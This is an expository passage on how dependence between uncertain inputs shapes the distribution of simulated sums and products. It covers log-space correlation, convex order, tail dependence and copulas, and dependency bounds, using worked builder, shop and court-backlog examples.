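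A few very large draws account for much of these means. The mean lies at the 84th percentile of revenue under independence and at the 92nd at a log correlation of 1. The simulated mean also becomes less reliable as correlation increases. Its standard error in a run of 10,000 trials is about 7% of the true mean under independence, but 50% at a log correlation of 1. Two runs of the same model can then produce very different means even though their medians agree closely.

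The mean of a quotient differs from the quotient of the means, even when the inputs are independent. The court's two inputs each have a mean 2.7 times their median, so dividing one mean by the other cancels this factor and gives the median waiting time. With independent inputs, the mean waiting time is 7.1 times the median, because a few trials combine a large backlog with a very low clearance rate. Positive correlation makes those trials rarer, and at a log correlation of 0.5 the mean falls to 2.7 times the median.

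### Correlation on raw values and on logarithms

All the correlations in the log-space formula are between logarithms. A modeller who calculates a correlation from untransformed data has to convert it first. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2023) gives the conversion for two lognormals with jointly normal logarithms:

raw correlation = (exp(ρσ₁σ₂) − 1) / √((exp(σ₁²) − 1)(exp(σ₂²) − 1))

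For the shop's two factors it gives these values:

| Correlation of logarithms | Correlation of raw values |
|---|---|
| −1 | −0.14 |
| −0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 |

The raw values are so lopsided because a lognormal quantity can rise far above its mean but can't fall below zero. The shop's mean number of customers is about 2,660 and mean spending is about $266. With a log correlation of 1, spending in a trial with 10,000 customers is $1,000, which is $734 above the mean. With a log correlation of −1, spending in that trial is $10, which is only $256 below the mean. The negative products of the two quantities' distances from their means are therefore much smaller in magnitude than the positive ones, and so is the resulting covariance.

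*Compatibility and attainability of matrices of correlation-based measures of concordance* (2018) explains that the raw correlation between two lognormals is lowest under perfect negative dependence and highest under perfect positive dependence. For the shop's factors, the lowest possible raw correlation is −0.14. An analyst who found −0.14 in data would probably dismiss it as negligible, although it would mean that revenue does not vary at all. If the analyst entered −0.14 as a log correlation, revenue would have a 95th percentile 20 times its median.

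If the two log standard deviations differ, the highest possible raw correlation is also below 1. *Improving lognormal models for cosmological fields* (2016) gives an example in which perfectly correlated logarithms produce a raw correlation of 0.94 and perfectly anticorrelated ones produce −0.58.

Mistakes with positive correlations are smaller but probably more common. A raw correlation of 0.5 between the shop's factors corresponds to a log correlation of 0.71, which puts the 95th percentile of revenue at 71 times its median. Treating the 0.5 as a log correlation puts it at 54 times the median. The distinction hardly matters when the distributions are narrow. If both factors had σ = 0.2, a log correlation of 0.5 would correspond to a raw correlation of 0.495.

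Rank correlation avoids most of the difficulty because taking logarithms does not change ranks. If the logarithms are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.5 between them corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.48, however wide the distributions are. Crystal Ball uses rank correlations, so a user who enters one comes close to specifying the log correlation without a conversion.

### Elasticities for other smooth models

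Many models are neither pure sums nor pure products. The builder's total might be hours × wage + materials, for example. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output for a one percent change in that input. In a product of powers, the elasticity is simply the exponent. In other smooth models it varies with the values of the inputs, but near their central values the elasticities can stand in for the exponents:

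Var(ln Y) ≈ Σ eᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ eᵢeⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

The approximation replaces the model with one that is linear in logarithms and has the same slopes at the central point. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) gives the equivalent for raw values, the standard method in measurement science. Its weights are sensitivity coefficients, the slopes of the output with respect to each input, and correlated inputs add covariance terms. Multiplying a sensitivity coefficient by its input and dividing by the output turns it into an elasticity.

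Suppose the central estimates are $60,000 for labour and $40,000 for materials. A one percent rise in either hours or wages adds $600 to the $100,000 total, so each has an elasticity of 0.6, while materials have one of 0.4. If every input has σ = 0.2, the log standard deviation of the total is about 0.19 under independence and 0.26 with a log correlation of 0.5 between every pair. A modeller can find elasticities without calculus by raising one input by one percent and rerunning the model. Multiplying two elasticities by the log correlation of their inputs then shows whether that correlation widens or narrows the output, and roughly by how much.

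The approximation fails when the elasticities change substantially over the range of the inputs. If the builder's hours could reach ten times their central value, labour would account for $600,000 of the $640,000 total cost, and the elasticity of hours would be 0.94 instead of 0.6. *Influence of passenger head-position uncertainty on infection risk predictions* (2026) makes the same criticism of first-order methods, which use only slopes, because in a nonlinear model a slope measured at one point does not hold over the whole range of an input. Higher-order corrections allow for curvature but remain sensitive to the step size used to estimate the slopes, especially if the model behaves differently in different parts of the range.

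The approximation can fail badly when the inputs have very wide distributions. Suppose two costs each have a median of $1,000 and a 95th percentile of $10,000, with a log correlation of −1. At the medians, both elasticities of the total are 0.5, so the approximation gives a variance of zero and a constant total of $2,000. But in a trial where one cost is $10,000, the other is $100 and the total is $10,100. The median total is about $2,960, and one total in twenty exceeds $15,600. The sum formula gives the correct standard deviation, which is only 7% lower than under independence because the raw correlation is only −0.14. With the same dependence, the product of the two costs would have no uncertainty.

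JCGM gives another example of the first-order formula for raw values failing, in the calibration of a power meter. The output is the sum of the squares of two normally distributed inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.005. When both inputs have a mean of zero, the output's slope with respect to each input is zero there, so the formula gives a standard deviation of zero whatever the correlation. The true standard deviation is 0.000050 if the inputs are uncorrelated and 0.000067 if their correlation is 0.9.

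If one of the inputs centres on 0.05 instead, ten standard deviations from zero, the first-order answer of 500 millionths is almost right. The true figures are 502 without correlation and 505 with it. JCGM warns that software could therefore pass tests with inputs far from zero, yet would give invalid results for inputs near zero. A correction for curvature gives the right answer for independent inputs, but the guide it comes from has no version for correlated ones. Simulation handles both cases and only requires drawing the inputs from their joint distribution.

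### Factors that can change sign

The log-space formula does not apply to a quantity that can be negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The rule that negative correlation narrows a product can then fail too. For example, a trader's daily profit might be the size of a position × the change in price, where the position is negative when the trader bets on a fall and both factors centre on zero.

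*The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal* (Gaunt, 2021) gives the mean and variance of the product of two jointly normal, zero-mean variables. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation on raw values is ρ, the product has a mean of ρ and a variance of 1 + ρ². Because ρ is squared, a correlation of either −0.5 or +0.5 raises the variance from 1 to 1.25, and a correlation of either −1 or +1 raises it to 2.

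At a correlation of 1, position and price change are always equal, so the profit is the square of a normal draw and is never negative. At −1, it is minus the square and is never positive. The two distributions are mirror images with the same variance, so a trader cannot tell from the variance alone whether a correlation makes large profits or large losses more likely. Weaker correlations also make the distribution lopsided. Gaunt's formulas for the tails imply that, at a correlation of 0.5, the probability of a large loss falls about three times as fast with its size as the probability of a large profit.

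Percentiles are harder to calculate for a product of correlated normal inputs than for lognormals. Gaunt reported in 2021 that no closed formula existed for the cumulative probabilities at a general correlation. *On the fully analytical cumulative distribution of product of correlated Gaussian random* (2025) describes an exact infinite-series solution, but simulation is simpler for most modellers.

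The exception matters only when the factors are negative fairly often. If two jointly normal factors have means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the variance of their product is:

m₁²s₂² + m₂²s₁² + 2m₁m₂ρs₁s₂ + s₁²s₂²(1 + ρ²)

The third term is the ordinary covariance effect, which changes sign with ρ, and the last term contains the effect that keeps the same sign. Suppose each mean is the same positive multiple of its standard deviation. If that multiple is 0.5, negative correlations weaker than −0.5 narrow the product, and stronger ones widen it. If the multiple is above 0.71, every negative correlation narrows the product, as happens with factors that are always positive. A normal factor with a mean of 0.71 standard deviations is still negative in about 24% of draws.

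## When stronger dependence is certain to widen the output

The formulas for sums and products describe an output's spread only by its variance, and a higher variance does not always mean greater risk. Here are two more ways to pair the builder's five labour costs with the five materials costs.

| Labour | Materials, correlation 0.75 | Total | Materials, correlation 0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
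| 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 30 | 80 |
| 60 | 30 | 90 | 25 | 85 |
| 70 | 60 | 130 | 20 | 90 |
| 80 | 40 | 120 | 60 | 140 |

The first pairing has the higher standard deviation, 26.5 against 22.8. But a builder with a credit limit of 130 never exceeds it with the first pairing, and exceeds it in one trial out of five with the second. We need a stricter test than variance to say that one whole distribution is wider than another.

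### Convex order

A function is convex if its graph never bends downward. Examples are the square of a number and the amount by which a cost exceeds a budget, which is zero up to the budget and rises steadily after it. One distribution is larger than another in convex order if it gives every convex function at least as high an expected value. The two means must then be equal, because rising and falling straight lines are both convex. The larger distribution also has at least as high a variance, but a higher variance does not guarantee that a distribution is larger in convex order, as the two pairings above show.

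Nobody has to check every convex function. Côté and Wang (2026), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, restate a textbook condition for distributions with finite means: the means are equal, and the expected excess over every threshold is at least as high. The expected excess is the average amount by which the output exceeds the threshold, with trials below it counted as zero. For the builder's three original runs it is:

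| Threshold | High with low | As drawn | High with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The order is the same at every other threshold, apart from ties, so convex order ranks all three runs. It cannot rank the pairings with correlations of 0.75 and 0.30, because the 0.75 pairing has the higher expected excess over 100 (10 against 8) but the 0.30 pairing has the higher expected excess over 130 (2 against 0).

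### The widest possible sum

For inputs with given marginals and finite means, perfect positive dependence gives the largest sum in convex order. To see why, suppose the builder's budget of 100 is split into 65 for labour and 35 for materials. In any trial, the overrun on the total is at most the labour overrun plus the materials overrun, because money left in one part can only offset an overrun in the other. The average labour overrun is 4 and the average materials overrun is 6, however labour and materials costs are paired, so the expected overrun on the total can never be more than 10.

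When labour and materials costs are paired in rank order, labour exceeds 65 in exactly the trials in which materials exceed 35. Neither part has money left while the other overruns, so the expected excess reaches its limit of 10. In the run as drawn, however, one trial pairs labour of 80 with materials of 20, and the 15 left over for materials cancels the labour overrun. The argument works for any threshold and any number of inputs, because under perfect positive dependence the threshold can always be split so that all the inputs cross their parts together.

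A five-row table is less of a special case than it seems, because reordering the columns of a table can approximate any dependence if there are enough rows, as Puccetti and Wang (2015) explain in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*. In *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums*, Yin and Zhu (2018) prove the theorem a different way and also prove its converse, that only perfect positive dependence gives a sum at least as wide as every alternative.

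The theorem also applies to products of positive inputs, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the inputs are perfectly positively dependent, so are their logarithms, and the logarithm of the product has its widest possible distribution. For a difference, or the logarithm of a quotient such as the court's waiting time, perfect negative dependence gives the widest distribution.

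### The narrowest possible sum

For two inputs, perfect negative dependence gives the smallest sum in convex order. There is no such general rule for three or more inputs, because they generally cannot all move perfectly against one another. *Joint Exclusivity* (2026) notes that this has led to several competing definitions of extreme negative dependence.

Sometimes there is no narrowest sum. Suppose a project has three fees, in thousands of dollars. The first is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 7, the second 0, 6 or 16, and the third 0, 7 or 12. Here are two arrangements of these values.

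| Second fee | First and third fees, arrangement A | Total | First and third fees, arrangement B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 and 12 | 19 | 7 and 7 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 and 7 | 15 | 0 and 12 | 18 |
| 16 | 0 and 0 | 16 | 2 and 0 | 18 |

Arrangement A never falls below 15, and arrangement B never rises above 18, so a sum narrower than both would have to stay between 15 and 18. No arrangement can do this, because when the second fee is 0, the other two add up to either at most 14 or exactly 19. Of the 36 possible arrangements, A has the lowest variance, but B has a lower expected excess over 18 than A. Wang and Wang make the general point that minimising variance and minimising expected excess can require different dependence.

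Yin and Zhu describe a useful exception for rare losses whose separate probabilities add up to no more than 100%. The total is then narrowest under a dependence that prevents any two losses from happening in the same trial.

### Stronger dependence short of the maximum

Most real inputs are partly dependent, so a modeller also needs to know whether stronger dependence widens the output. A higher correlation does not guarantee that it will, as the pairings with correlations of 0.75 and 0.30 show. An increase in the supermodular order, a stricter ranking of dependence, does guarantee it.

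A function of several inputs is supermodular if raising one input adds at least as much to the function's value when another input is high as when that other input is low. The builder's overrun above 100 is an example. Raising materials from 20 to 40 adds nothing to the overrun when labour costs 60, but adds 20 when labour costs 80. *Exchangeable FGM copulas* (2022) defines one joint distribution as larger in the supermodular order than another with the same marginals if it gives every supermodular function at least as high an expected value. *Generalized FGM dependence* (2024) notes that any convex function of a sum is supermodular in the inputs, so a larger joint distribution in this order always gives a sum that is at least as large in convex order.

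A simple test for two inputs is whether, at every pair of levels, the chance that both inputs fall at or below those levels is at least as high under one pairing as under the other. *Comparison results for positive supermodular dependent Markov tree distributions* (2024) lists this among the equivalent orders for two inputs. Neither of the builder's two new pairings passes the test against the other. Labour is at most 60 and materials at most 30 in three trials of the first pairing and two of the second, but labour is at most 70 and materials at most 40 in three trials of the first and four of the second.

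The modeller can skip the test in the most common kind of model. Raising any of the correlations of a jointly normal distribution moves it up in the supermodular order, according to *Stochastic ordering in multivariate extremes* (2022), provided the new correlations are possible together. Applying an increasing function to each input, such as the exponential, preserves this order. So if a model draws lognormal inputs whose logarithms are jointly normal, raising a correlation between the logarithms can't narrow the sum of the inputs or the logarithm of their product.

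A product of positive factors is supermodular, a result that *Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (2019) gives in a more general form. For example, an extra dollar of spending per customer adds more revenue when the shop has more customers. Stronger dependence therefore raises the mean of the product or leaves it unchanged, for any number of factors. If the shop's forecast had a third factor as uncertain as the other two, the mean would be 19 times the median under independence and about 360 times the median with a correlation of 0.5 between the logs of every pair. The expected excess over every threshold still rises, although convex order cannot compare two products with different means.

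Perfect positive dependence does not always give the highest expected value of a supermodular function, even when the expected values are finite, although several standard textbooks state that it does. Côté and Wang found a counterexample with three inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. Their function, 1/x + 1/y − 2/z, averages zero under perfect positive dependence but about 1.39 under another dependence. The counterexample works because each term has an infinite mean by itself. The theorem about sums still holds, as does the textbook claim for supermodular functions that are continuous and bounded.

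### What "fatter tails" means

With stronger dependence in this sense, a sum's expected excess over any high threshold rises or stays the same, and so does its expected shortfall below any low threshold. The tails are fatter in that respect, but not every high percentile necessarily rises.

An output's cumulative curve gives the chance that the output is at or below each value. If one curve lay entirely below another, its output would be more likely to exceed every level and would have a higher mean. Two different sums with equal means therefore have curves that cross at least once, and on one side of a crossing the wider sum has the lower percentiles. With jointly normal inputs, the curves cross only at the mean, so every percentile above the 50th rises with correlation when the inputs are added. With other distributions, the curves can cross at a much higher percentile. When the builder's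 costs are paired high with high instead of as drawn, the median total falls from 100 to 90, the second-highest total stays at 110, and only the highest rises, from 120 to 140.

*VaR VS. EXPECTED TAIL LOSS*, an article in GlobalCapital by the economist Kevin Dowd, gives an example in which the crossing lies beyond the 95th percentile. A trader holds two positions, each with a 4% chance of losing £100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing. Dowd compares each position with their total when the two are independent; the other columns are calculated from these figures.

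| Total loss | Never both | Independent | Perfect positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 0 | 92% | 92.16% | 96% |
| Chance of 100 | 8% | 7.68% | 0% |
| Chance of 200 | 0% | 0.16% | 4% |
| Mean | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 95th percentile | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 97th percentile | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Expected excess over 50 | 4 | 4.08 | 6 |
| Expected excess over 100 | 0 | 0.16 | 4 |

Perfect positive dependence puts both losses in the same trials, so more trials have no loss at all. It therefore looks safer than independence at the 95th percentile, where the loss is £0 rather than £100, but worse at the 97th, where the loss is £200 rather than £100. A trader who can't afford any loss is better off with perfect dependence, which roughly halves the chance of one, but a trader with £100 in reserve is far worse off, because the chance of ruin rises from 0.16% to 4%.

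Dowd recommends measuring the average loss in the tail instead of a percentile. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is about 103 under independence and 160 under perfect positive dependence, and it never falls when the output becomes larger in convex order.

The reversal also occurs when losses are not all-or-nothing. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two assets whose returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but each asset also has a separate 0.9% chance of dropping by a further 10. The 99th percentile of the combined loss is 9.8 if the assets are independent and 6.2 if they always move together.

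Going further into the tail usually restores the expected order, but how far depends on the model. Daníelsson and colleagues prove this for a wide class of losses with power-law tails and finite means. Hofert and McNeil (2015), in *Subadditivity of value-at-risk for bernoulli random variables*, find the same for portfolios of bonds, but add that for any percentile it is possible to construct a portfolio that reverses the expected order. In Dowd's example, lowering the chance of each loss from 4% to 0.8% produces the reversal at the 99th percentile.

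Under perfect positive dependence, each percentile of a total is the sum of the same percentiles of the inputs. Other forms of dependence can push the total's 95th percentile above the sum of the inputs' 95th percentiles, so a modeller who wants the true limits on a percentile needs dependency bounds.

### Inputs with infinite means

The crossing argument relies on the two sums having the same finite mean. Some distributions have no finite mean, because very large values are so common that the average keeps growing with more draws instead of settling. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) lists published examples, including losses from natural disasters and cyberattacks. No real loss is infinite, but *Risk aggregation and stochastic dominance for a class of heavy-tailed distributions* (Chen and Shneer, 2025) explains that such distributions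 often fit extreme data better than the alternatives.

A modeller can accidentally create an input with an infinite mean by dividing by a quantity that may be close to zero. Suppose a case has to pass through two courts in turn. Each has a backlog of 100 cases and clears between 0 and 100 a month, with every rate equally likely. Rates near zero make the mean waiting time infinite. The chance that the two waits together exceed t months is 2/t if the courts always have the same rate, and 2/t + 2 ln(t − 1)/t² if their rates are independent.

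| Total wait longer than | Same rate | Independent rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 63.7% |
| 20 months | 10% | 11.5% |
| 200 months | 1% | 1.03% |

The extra term is positive for every possible t above the two-month minimum, so the curves never cross there. For each such t, a wait longer than t is more likely under independence.

This is one case of a broader result. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) traces that result from a 2002 special case with two inputs, through Rustam Ibragimov's 2005 proof for one family of distributions, to recent theorems for many others. In every version, an average of independent inputs is at least as likely as a single input to exceed any given level. Under perfect positive dependence, the average of identically distributed inputs equals a single input, so independence gives the larger totals.

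Suppose that, far out in the tail, the chance that an input exceeds x falls in proportion to x^−α, where α is the tail index. If two such inputs are independent and their total exceeds a very high level, it is almost always because one of them does so alone. The total is therefore about twice as likely to exceed that level as one given input is. Under perfect positive dependence, both inputs only need to exceed half the level, which is 2^α times as likely as one given input exceeding all of it. Perfect dependence therefore makes a huge total twice as likely as independence does when α = 2, but about 29% less likely when α = 0.5. The two probabilities are equal at α = 1, where the mean also becomes infinite and a formula for percentiles in Daníelsson and colleagues' paper changes sign. The courts have α = 1, so their two columns converge.

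Chen and Shneer describe the same mechanism in terms of moderate values. When one input is moderate, positive dependence makes the others more likely to be moderate too, so fewer trials contain an enormous value. They illustrate this with "deadly risks", which are either zero or infinite, so one infinite risk makes the total infinite. With ten such risks, each with a 1% chance of being infinite, the total is infinite in 9.6% of trials under independence and in only 1% under perfect positive dependence.

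The results are less clear-cut between those extremes. Miao and colleagues study losses that are each the product of a common shock and an individual factor. They ask when spreading a fixed exposure over several losses gives percentiles at least as high as the combined percentiles of the separate holdings. This holds for every possible set of individual factors exactly when the shock has the distribution of a positive quantity divided by an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. They also warn that this ordering of percentiles can fail under other kinds of positive dependence.

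All of this is consistent with the theorem that perfect positive dependence gives the largest sum in convex order. Côté and Wang prove that the theorem still holds for infinite means, but convex order then no longer measures spread in the ordinary sense. When the mean is infinitely high, smaller outputs are further from it. For the two courts, perfect dependence ranks higher in convex order because it produces more short waits.

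How the modeller treats values near zero can therefore determine which assumption gives the higher percentile. If each court clears at least one case a month, the mean wait is finite and the curves must cross again, which they do at about 27 months, near the 93rd percentile. Waits of more than 20 months are still more likely under independence (9.7% against 9.1%), but waits of more than 50 months are more likely under perfect dependence (3.0% against 2.4%).

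## Why one correlation coefficient does not settle the tails

A correlation coefficient summarizes a joint distribution in one number. For given marginals, that number determines the standard deviation of a sum, but it only loosely constrains the chance of an extreme total. These two pairings of the builder's costs both have a correlation of exactly zero.

| Labour | Materials, pairing A | Total | Materials, pairing B | Total |
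|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 50 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 110 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 25 | 85 |
| 70 | 60 | 130 | 40 | 110 |
| 80 | 25 | 105 | 30 | 110 |

In both pairings, the totals average 95 and have a standard deviation of 20. A builder with a credit limit of 120 exceeds it in one of five trials with pairing A and in none with pairing B. If the limit is 100, pairing B is worse, with overruns in three of five trials compared with two for pairing A.

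### Zero correlation and independence

In these pairings, the labour cost determines the materials cost exactly, so the two are far from independent. Their correlation is zero only because the positive and negative products of their distances from their averages cancel.

Ferson and colleagues examined how much the distribution of a sum can vary when its two inputs have zero correlation. Each input was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. They drew ten patterns that pair every value of one input with a single value of the other and have a correlation of zero or very close to it. Across these patterns, the smallest possible sum ranges from 2 to 14, and the chance of a sum below 14 ranges from zero to almost 30%. If the inputs were independent, that chance would be 12.5%. They also calculated bounds that cover every joint distribution with these marginals and zero correlation,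 and found that the chance can be as high as about 40%.

If the inputs are jointly normal, their correlation and marginals determine the whole joint distribution, including its tails. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) calls linear correlation a natural measure for such inputs and for the elliptical distributions, a somewhat wider family. Ferson and colleagues warn that it is not enough for each input to be normal by itself, because two normal inputs can be uncorrelated and still dependent.

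A simulation program needs a full joint distribution to draw samples, so it has to supply whatever the user's marginals and correlation coefficient leave unspecified. The missing part is the copula, the rule that joins given marginals into a joint distribution. *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (Haas 1999) reports that most programs use the reordering method of Iman and Conover, and that the choice of method can change the output substantially. The manual for Dakota, a program from Sandia National Laboratories, cites Iman's work and specifies rank correlations when the user chooses a sampling method. A user who enters a correlation of 0.5 in such a program has therefore accepted one particular copula, probably without knowing it.

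### Tail dependence

Ferson and colleagues point out that the copula that comes with the Iman–Conover method is essentially that of a joint normal distribution. The copula affects how often two inputs are extreme together. Their (upper) tail dependence is the limit of the probability that one input exceeds a given percentile when the other exceeds its own, as that percentile rises from the 95th to the 99th, the 99.9th, and so on. It is zero for independent inputs and 1 under perfect positive dependence. Kousky and Cooke note that it is also zero for jointly normal inputs at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

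A common alternative is the t copula. To simulate it, the computer draws a jointly normal pair and divides both values by the same random number. When that number is small, both values become extreme. A parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how much the divisor varies. The table compares the two copulas at a correlation of 0.5, with four degrees of freedom for the t copula. Each entry is the chance that one input exceeds the given percentile if the other does.

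| Percentile | Independent | Jointly normal | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |
| Limit (tail dependence) | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The last entry comes from a formula in lecture notes from TU Graz (2020). According to the same notes, Kendall's rank correlation, another common coefficient, depends on the correlation in the same way for both copulas. It is one third for both here, so it does not distinguish them either. Even with a correlation of zero, the t copula has a tail dependence of about 8%.

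Both inputs exceed their 99.9th percentiles in about one trial in 18,000 with the normal copula and one in 3,800 with the t copula. If the real inputs resemble the t copula, simulating them with the normal copula, as is usual, makes these joint extremes look nearly five times as rare as they are. Changing the marginals doesn't help, because the copula alone determines tail dependence. Two lognormal inputs with jointly normal logarithms have no tail dependence, however wide their distributions are.

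Real losses are sometimes largely unrelated most of the time but extreme together. Kousky and Cooke compared wind and flood insurance payments in Florida by county and month from 2002 to 2006. A river can flood without high winds, and a windstorm can pass without enough rain for a flood, so the two kinds of damage are often largely unrelated, but a severe hurricane causes both. When they ranked the payments of each kind and plotted the ranks against each other, they found a cluster of points where both payments were among the largest.

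Tail dependence is also a single number, and it describes only the limit, at ever more extreme values. Suppose two inputs are independent except in the most extreme one in a million of their values, where they move together perfectly. Their tail dependence is 1, yet the 99th percentile of their sum is almost the same as if they were fully independent. *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification* makes the related point that positive tail dependence does not always mean that an insurer benefits less from combining risks.

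### The limits when the dependence is unknown

A modeller who knows each input's distribution but not how the inputs depend on each other can calculate the highest and lowest possible probability of any output, called the dependency bounds. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) traces the problem for a sum to Andrey Kolmogorov and its solution to G. D. Makarov and Ludger Rüschendorf, who found it independently in 1982.

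The upper bound follows from splitting a budget, as in the argument about expected overruns. Divide a credit limit z into x for labour and y for materials. The total can exceed z only if labour exceeds x or materials exceed y. The chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so:

P(total > z) ≤ P(labour > x) + P(materials > y)

This is true for every split of z, and the split with the smallest right-hand side gives the upper bound. (If the smallest value is above 1, the bound is 1.)

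For the lower bound, note that the total is certain to exceed z if labour exceeds x and materials exceed y. The chance that two events both happen is at least the sum of their chances minus 1:

P(total > z) ≥ P(labour > x) + P(materials > y) − 1

Here the split with the largest right-hand side gives the bound, or zero if every split gives a negative number.

Suppose the credit limit is 115, split into 70 for labour and 45 for materials. The total can exceed 115 only if labour costs more than 70 or materials cost more than 45. Each has a probability of 1/5, so the chance of an overrun is at most 40%. No other split gives a smaller upper bound. The lower bound is zero. The table repeats the calculation for other limits and adds the results for full independence, in which all 25 combinations of the two costs are equally likely.

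| Chance of a total above | Lowest possible | Independent | Perfect positive dependence | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 68% | 60% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 32% | 40% | 60% |
| 115 | 0% | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| 130 | 0% | 4% | 20% | 20% |

Perfect positive dependence gives the widest total in convex order, but it doesn't give the highest chance of exceeding 115. It pairs the two largest costs, labour of 80 and materials of 60, for a total of 140, which is 25 above that threshold. Pairing labour of 80 with materials of 40, and labour of 70 with materials of 60, moves some of that excess to a second trial, so the totals are 120 and 130 and both exceed 115.

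Schneider (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum*, gives the bounds in closed form for two normal inputs with the same standard deviation. The formula implies that the highest possible chance of the total exceeding any given level above its mean is exactly twice the chance under perfect positive dependence. If each standard deviation is 10, the chance that the total exceeds its mean by 32.9 or more is 1% under independence, 5% under perfect positive dependence, and at most 10% under any form of dependence.

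The same doubling applies to the logarithm of a product. Perfect positive dependence puts the 95th percentile of the shop's revenue at $10 million, but other kinds of dependence can raise it to about $24 million, the product of the two 97.5th percentiles. The same argument gives bounds for differences, with the sign of the subtracted input reversed, and for quotients, with the sign of the divisor's logarithm reversed.

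### How little the correlation narrows the bounds

Learning the correlation may not shrink the bounds much, as the builder's two uncorrelated pairings suggest. Pairing A exceeds 80 in two trials out of five, which is the lowest frequency possible with any dependence, and pairing B exceeds 100 in three out of five, which is the highest. Knowing that the correlation is zero therefore rules out neither the lowest frequency at 80 nor the highest at 100.

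Ferson and colleagues tested this with an optimisation program that searches all joint distributions with given marginals and a given correlation. For two inputs, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 4, most of the uncertainty about the sum remained after they set the correlation to zero. They then tried the numbers from 1 to 25, in case the result was due to the small number of values. A correlation of zero again narrowed the bounds slightly in the middle and not at all in the tails. A correlation of 0.5 narrowed them a little more overall, but left them almost as wide in the tails.

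Without any information about dependence, the chance of a sum of 6 or less can be as high as 20%, against 2.4% under independence. It reaches 20% when the values from 1 to 5 are paired in reverse order, 1 with 5, 2 with 4 and so on, so that all five pairs add up to 6. These pairs contribute positive covariance because both numbers are low. Pairing the remaining 20 values in nearly reverse order contributes enough negative covariance to bring the correlation to zero, but the chance of a sum of 6 or less is still about eight times what it is under independence.

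Without information about dependence, the probability of a sum below 14 is at most 48%. Knowing that the correlation is zero lowers this bound by about 8 percentage points, but knowing that it is 0.5 doesn't lower the bound. Pairing the values 1 to 12 of one input with 12 to 1 of the other, and 13 to 25 with 25 to 13, gives a correlation of exactly 0.5 and a sum of 13 in 48% of trials.

A correlation averages over the whole joint distribution, while the chance of an extreme sum depends on one corner of it, so a modeller can change that corner and keep the same correlation by adjusting the rest. For the two normal inputs discussed earlier, the chance of an extreme sum reaches its 10% upper bound when the top tenth of one input is paired with the top tenth of the other in reverse order. The other nine tenths can be paired in any way, and depending on the pairing, the overall correlation can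 be anything from 0 to about 0.96. Even knowing that the correlation is exactly 0.9 would therefore leave the bound at 10%.

Ferson and colleagues add that a correlation near zero is the least informative, because so many joint distributions share it. As the correlation approaches its highest or lowest possible value, fewer joint distributions are possible, until only perfect positive or negative dependence remains.

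Knowing only the sign of the dependence also helps little. Ferson and colleagues count two inputs as positively dependent only if both are low together at least as often as they would be under independence, whatever levels count as low. Even a correlation of 0.999 doesn't guarantee this. With positive dependence in this sense, the chance that both normal inputs stay below their 95th percentiles is at least 0.95², or 90.25%, compared with at least 90% under any dependence. The upper bound on the chance of a total more than 32.9 above its mean therefore falls from 10% to 9.75%. In Ferson and colleagues' example with the numbers from 1 to 25, the bounds tightened noticeably in the middle and least at the tails.

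### Varying the correlation from −1 to 1

When modellers don't know a correlation, they often run the model with several values and report how much the answer changes. Ferson and Hajagos (2006) argue in *Varying correlation coefficients can underestimate uncertainty in probabilistic models* that this method cannot reveal the full range of possible results, even if the values run from −1 to 1. Each run changes the strength of the dependence but keeps the form that the software provides, so the runs never include nonlinear kinds of dependence.

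Ferson and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sum of two inputs that are each uniform between 2 and 13. Under perfect negative dependence the sum is always 15, and under perfect positive dependence it is uniform between 4 and 26. Plotted as cumulative curves, the results for all the correlations form a slanted hourglass with its waist at 15. The dependency bounds form a parallelogram that contains the hourglass and is much larger. These are some of the probabilities behind the two shapes:

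| Chance that the sum exceeds | Independent | Correlation varied from −1 to 1 | Any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | 12.5% | 0% to 25% | 0% to 50% |
| 24.9 | 0.5% | 0% to 5% | 0% to 10% |

The gap is largest in the middle, where the probability that the sum exceeds 15 can range from 0% to practically 100%, depending on how the inputs are paired. One pairing makes the inputs add up to 15.1 in 99% of trials and to about 4 in the rest, while others put almost all the sums just below 15. With the usual symmetric copulas, the sum exceeds 15 in half of all trials at every correlation above −1, so a modeller who varied only the correlation would wrongly conclude that dependence hardly matters there. Zhang and Richardson discuss this case for inputs between 0 and 1 and show that joint distributions can come arbitrarily close to the upper end of the range without reaching it.

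In this example, varying the correlation understates the upper bound on the chance of exceeding 24.9 by a factor of two. Assuming independence understates it by a factor of twenty and gives a tenth of the chance under perfect dependence. Varying the correlation is incomplete, but for a sum of two inputs it captures a good part of what could go wrong in the tails.

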